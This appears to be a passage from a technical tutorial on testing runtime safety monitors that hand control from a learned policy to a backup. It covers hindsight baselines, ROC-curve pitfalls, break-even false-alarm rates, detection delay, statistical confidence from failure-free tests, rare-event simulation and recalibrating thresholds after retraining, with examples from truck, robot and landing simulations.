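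However, beating random switching is weak evidence that a monitor works. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues inverted their progress monitor so that it treated a lack of progress as a good sign, and it still beat random alarms in all four test settings. They also tried a clock that stopped any attempt still running at step 168. The clock added about 0.004 resets per completed task, compared with 0.084 for the real progress monitor. Testers should therefore also try a clock wherever failed episodes tend to run longer than successful ones.

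A switch with **perfect hindsight** would avoid all 12 of the disagreement switch's collisions and complete 46 more crossings, which is the most a better trigger could gain. In the remaining 4 episodes it can only keep the truck waiting, so a safe crossing there would need a better backup or a better learned policy. Trying every sequence of switches is impossible for a 100-step episode, which has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, but trying a single permanent handover at each step takes only 100 runs. The tester can also approximate the best rule by training one directly in the test environments, as Danesh and colleagues did.

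Hindsight also uses information that no trigger could have. If a car turns off the road half the time, a rule based on what the driver did will beat any rule that has to decide beforehand. The tester can get a fairer limit by running each policy many times from the same state and switching wherever the backup does better on average.

### Harm, performance and fallback rate

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, condense such comparisons into three numbers. Let $S$ measure safety and $M$ measure success at the task:

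$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{switch}} - S_{\text{alone}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{switch}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{alone}} - M_{\text{switch}}$$

"Alone" is the learned policy without a switch, and "perfect" is a model that makes no mistakes. Let $S$ be the share of episodes without a collision and $M$ the share of successful crossings. The switch in the table then has a safety gain of 2.8 percentage points, a residual hazard of 1.2 points and an availability cost of 1.0 point. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the learned policy alone, which is 4.0 points here. The availability cost can be much higher. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested a combination of three kinds of monitor on a vision network for landing. The combination correctly rejected about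 half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 30 points.

These numbers describe only one threshold, so the tester can also vary the threshold and plot collisions and successful crossings against the fallback rate, marking the frozen setting. Both curves run from the results for never switching to those for always using the backup. With a good trigger, collisions fall steeply at first because the backup takes over in the most dangerous states. If the collision curve stays close to the one for random switching, the timing of the trigger adds little. If collisions rise as the fallback rate grows, the backup is taking over in states it can't handle.

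### Why the area under the ROC curve can mislead

The ROC curve plots the share of dangerous states a trigger detects against the share of safe states in which it gives a false alarm, at every threshold. The area under the curve therefore averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use.

Suppose trigger A scores every dangerous state higher than 90% of safe states, but the dangerous states are spread evenly among the top 10% of safe ones. Trigger B scores 80% of dangerous states higher than any safe state, and the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as safe states.

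| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Dangerous states detected at 1% false alarms | 10% | 80% |
| Dangerous states detected at 10% false alarms | 100% | 82% |
| False alarms when detecting 95% | 9.5% | 75% |

Trigger A has the larger area and far fewer false alarms at a 95% detection rate, another common measure. But if the truck can tolerate false alarms in only 1% of safe steps, A misses nine in ten dangerous states, while B misses two in ten. The test report should therefore state the detection rate at the highest false-alarm rate the system can tolerate.

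That rate can be very low. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated it for an alarm that stops the robot and resets the task. They counted one reset as 1 and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. One of their two robots failed in 13.7% of episodes, always by running out of time, which cost 0.227. A perfect detector that stopped every failed attempt at once would save that amount each time. An unnecessary stop would cost up to about 1.3, for the reset and a new attempt. The savings and losses balance when the false-alarm rate $f$ satisfies:

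$$0.137 \times 0.227 = 0.863 \times 1.3 \times f$$

This gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 2.8% of successful episodes, or up to 3.3% if false alarms come early enough to save some time. The real progress monitor missed some failures and caught the rest late, so its break-even rate was only 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, which made the robot less efficient than it was with no monitor, even though the monitor's ROC area was well above chance.

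False alarms do less harm when the backup takes less time than a reset. When the same alarms triggered a short scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra time lost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was clearly better than never stepping in on the two main tests. With weakened robots that failed more often, one monitor reduced the time lost in three of six tests. These results come from simulated tasks where a failure wasted only time, and more false alarms are acceptable when the switch prevents crashes.

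A monitor can also get a high ROC area by tracking elapsed time rather than danger. All the failed robot episodes ran to the limit of 220 steps, so counting steps separated failures from successes with an area of 1.000. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used only scores from early in each task, the progress monitor's area dropped from 0.979 to 0.637. Mittag and colleagues found a similar problem with a detector whose apparent area was 0.901. It scored 0.812 even on flights with no fault, because its readings rose towards the end of every flight. When they compared faulty and normal flights at the same time step, its area fell to 0.539. The truck's tester can guard against this by comparing dangerous and safe states at similar points in the crossing.

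### Detection delay and what happens after each switch

A monitor's average detection delay depends on how the tester counts the failures it misses. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages over detected failures only, while *ReAP* (2026) counts a missed failure as the longest possible delay. Suppose ten episodes of 100 steps end in failure. Monitor X detects one failure at step 5 and misses the other nine, while Monitor Y detects all ten at step 30. Averaged over detected failures only, X looks faster, with a delay of 5 steps compared with 30 for Y. If each miss counts as 100 steps, X's average rises to 90.5 and Y's stays at 30.

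A trigger can also rank states well but respond too late. The detector with the best average area in the landing tests, 0.874, took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal flights, and many faulty flights did not exceed that score until near the end. An ensemble that predicted the craft's next state, rather than Q-values, had a lower area of 0.720 but raised the alarm after 132 steps.

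An alarm's delay matters only if it leaves the backup too little time to help, as when the truck can no longer stop before the line. The tester should report the share of dangerous episodes in which the alarm came in time, and compare it with the share for random alarms. In one set of robot tests, random alarms came too late in about 73% of the failures that had been recoverable at some point, so a high share of late alarms does not by itself show that a monitor's timing is poor.

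Running both policies from every state in which the switch fired sorts the takeovers into four groups:

| Learned policy continues | Backup takes over | Result of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Rescue |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Unnecessary, with some delay |
| Succeeds | Fails | Harm |
| Fails | Fails | Too late, or the wrong backup |

When both fail, the tester can restart the backup from earlier and earlier states. If the backup succeeds from one of them, the alarm came too late, and if it never succeeds, an earlier alarm would not have helped. In one of the robot tests, only 14 of 66 failed episodes contained a point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding by carrying on. Adding a scripted recovery raised that number to 34. In the other 32, neither option had a good chance of success at any point.

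One run per policy is too few when outcomes depend partly on chance. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran each option four times from a saved state, and 16 times when the results were close. They also checked that a restored simulation repeated the original exactly, and one of these checks revealed an error in how the simulation reproduced noisy camera images.

### How much a clean test proves

The 3/$n$ limit used earlier to check the backup policy comes from a short calculation. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time satisfies:

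$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 1,000 episodes has no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. One failure in $n$ episodes raises the upper limit from about 3/$n$ to 4.7/$n$, and two failures raise it to 6.3/$n$.

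Three settings in the 2021 intersection tests had a collision rate of 0.0%. Hoel and colleagues tested five trained agents on the same 1,000 episodes, so the results should not be counted as 5,000 independent runs, which would support a claim that the rate is below 0.06%. Suppose 1 episode in 2,000 contains a situation in which every agent would crash. There is a 61% chance that a set of 1,000 episodes contains no such situation, in which case all five agents would have a clean record. For dangers shared by all the agents, the test only supports a claim that the rate is below 0.3%.

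Testing the five agents helps estimate whether another agent trained the same way would also be safe. Even if all five pass, as many as 45% of training runs could still produce an agent that fails the test, because at that failure rate five agents would all pass about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A designer who plans to deploy one particular agent should test that agent on many new episodes.

The reported collision rates of zero also come from comparing several thresholds on the same episodes, which makes them look better than they would if the threshold had been chosen in advance. A system with a true collision rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a collision. If a designer tests three such systems on separate sets of 1,000 episodes, there is a 75% chance that at least one has no collisions. One collision in 5,000 runs would also appear as 0.0% after rounding,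 because the rate is 0.02%. Hoel and colleagues state that every collision disappeared in the setting that combined both kinds of uncertainty.

### Stress tests and rare-event simulation

Ordinary episodes contain few dangers, so most add little information about the switch. A stress test creates the danger on purpose, for instance by making every crossing car fast. It shows where the switch fails, but the tester needs to know how common the danger is to estimate how often the switch would fail in ordinary episodes.

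Importance sampling combines the two. The simulator produces rare situations more often than they occur on the road, and the tester gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{episode } i \text{ fails}]\; \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

$p(x_i)$ is the probability of the situation on the road, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the simulator. Suppose fast cars appear in 1 in 1,000 real crossings, and the tester puts them in half of 10,000 simulated crossings. Each collision with a fast car then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100 of the 5,000 fast-car crossings end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, or 2 collisions per 100,000 crossings. Ordinary simulation would take about 50,000 crossings to produce one collision.

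If fast cars are five times as common as the tester assumes, the true rate of collisions with them is five times the estimate. The method also doesn't improve the estimate for dangers that the tester did not make more frequent. The 5,000 ordinary episodes without a collision support an upper limit of 0.06% on the collision rate. That limit is 30 times the estimate for fast cars, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about ordinary traffic.

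Another method, called splitting, does not require a list of dangers. When the truck comes within, say, 5 metres of a car, the simulator saves its state and restarts from there many times with different random events. If 1 episode in 100 gets that close and 1 restart in 100 ends in a collision, the collision rate is about 1 in 10,000 episodes. This works only if restarts from the same state can end differently and if collisions develop through such close approaches. Both methods are also subject to every error in the simulator, including missing hazards.

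### Watching the switch in operation

Tracking the fallback rate is the easiest way to detect that conditions have changed. Suppose the switch interrupted 5% of crossings in testing, and a fleet makes 1,000 crossings a day. If the interruptions are independent, the daily count averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so the operator should investigate a count above 71 or below 29. Interruptions tend to cluster, so the operator should widen these limits to match the variation between normal days.

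A low number of switches to the backup policy can be as serious as a high one. If a faulty sensor stops reporting distant cars, the road looks empty and familiar, so the networks' value estimates agree and the truck pulls out without switching to the backup.

Slow changes may never cross a daily limit. A cumulative sum, one of the detectors in the landing tests, adds up small excesses:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + x_t - 50 - 5)$$

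Here $x_t$ is the day's count, 50 is the normal average and 5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. If the count rises to 60 and stays there, $g$ grows by 5 a day and reaches an alarm level of 30 on the sixth day. This method suits lasting shifts in daily counts, but in the landing tests it did no better than chance at detecting faults within a single flight.

The fallback rate does not include dangerous states that the switch missed. The operator should therefore log a random sample of steps without an alarm, as well as every state that caused a switch. If reviewers find no danger in 10,000 randomly sampled steps without an alarm, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such steps are dangerous. Each record needs the full input, every network's estimate, the action each policy proposed and the software version, so that engineers can replay the state in a simulator.

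### Retraining and recalibrating

Hoel and colleagues suggest that disagreement may be even more important for finding situations that need more training than for triggering a backup. When an agent trained in simulation is uncertain on the road, engineers can add that situation to the simulator. They should first divide the log into one part for training and another for calibration and testing, because a state the networks have trained on can no longer be used to test how they respond to new ones. They should also keep all the states from one trip in the same part.

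Retraining makes the old threshold unreliable, because disagreement shrinks as training proceeds. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a dangerous state has a variance of 1.6. If retraining cuts every variance to a quarter, that state falls to 0.4 and the truck no longer switches, even if its learned policy handles the state as badly as before. The fallback rate also falls, which looks like progress. The designer therefore has to set the threshold again after every retraining, using states the new networks have not seen.

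In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) used such a cycle to decide when a policy trained in simulation was ready for a real four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the robot and measured how much an ensemble of value networks disagreed about them. After training with up to 1 kilogram added to or removed from the robot's body, the disagreement was above the threshold, so they did not deploy the new policy. They widened the range to 3 kilograms, trained further and recalculated the threshold, and the disagreement was then below it for all the recordings. The robot then walked on concrete, carpet and terrazzo in 60-second trials with a 3-kilogram load, without a failure.

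This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even ten trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The recordings also came from the default policy, and a new policy may take the robot into states the default policy never reached.

Deployment can eventually provide far more evidence than testing. A fleet that makes 100,000 crossings a day could support a claim that its collision rate is below one in a million after 30 days without a collision, if the crossings were independent. But those 3 million crossings are evidence about only one version of the system, and the count restarts from zero after each retraining. An operator who retrains every week never collects a month of evidence about any version. This is a reason to retrain in larger, less frequent steps and to repeat the full test before each release.
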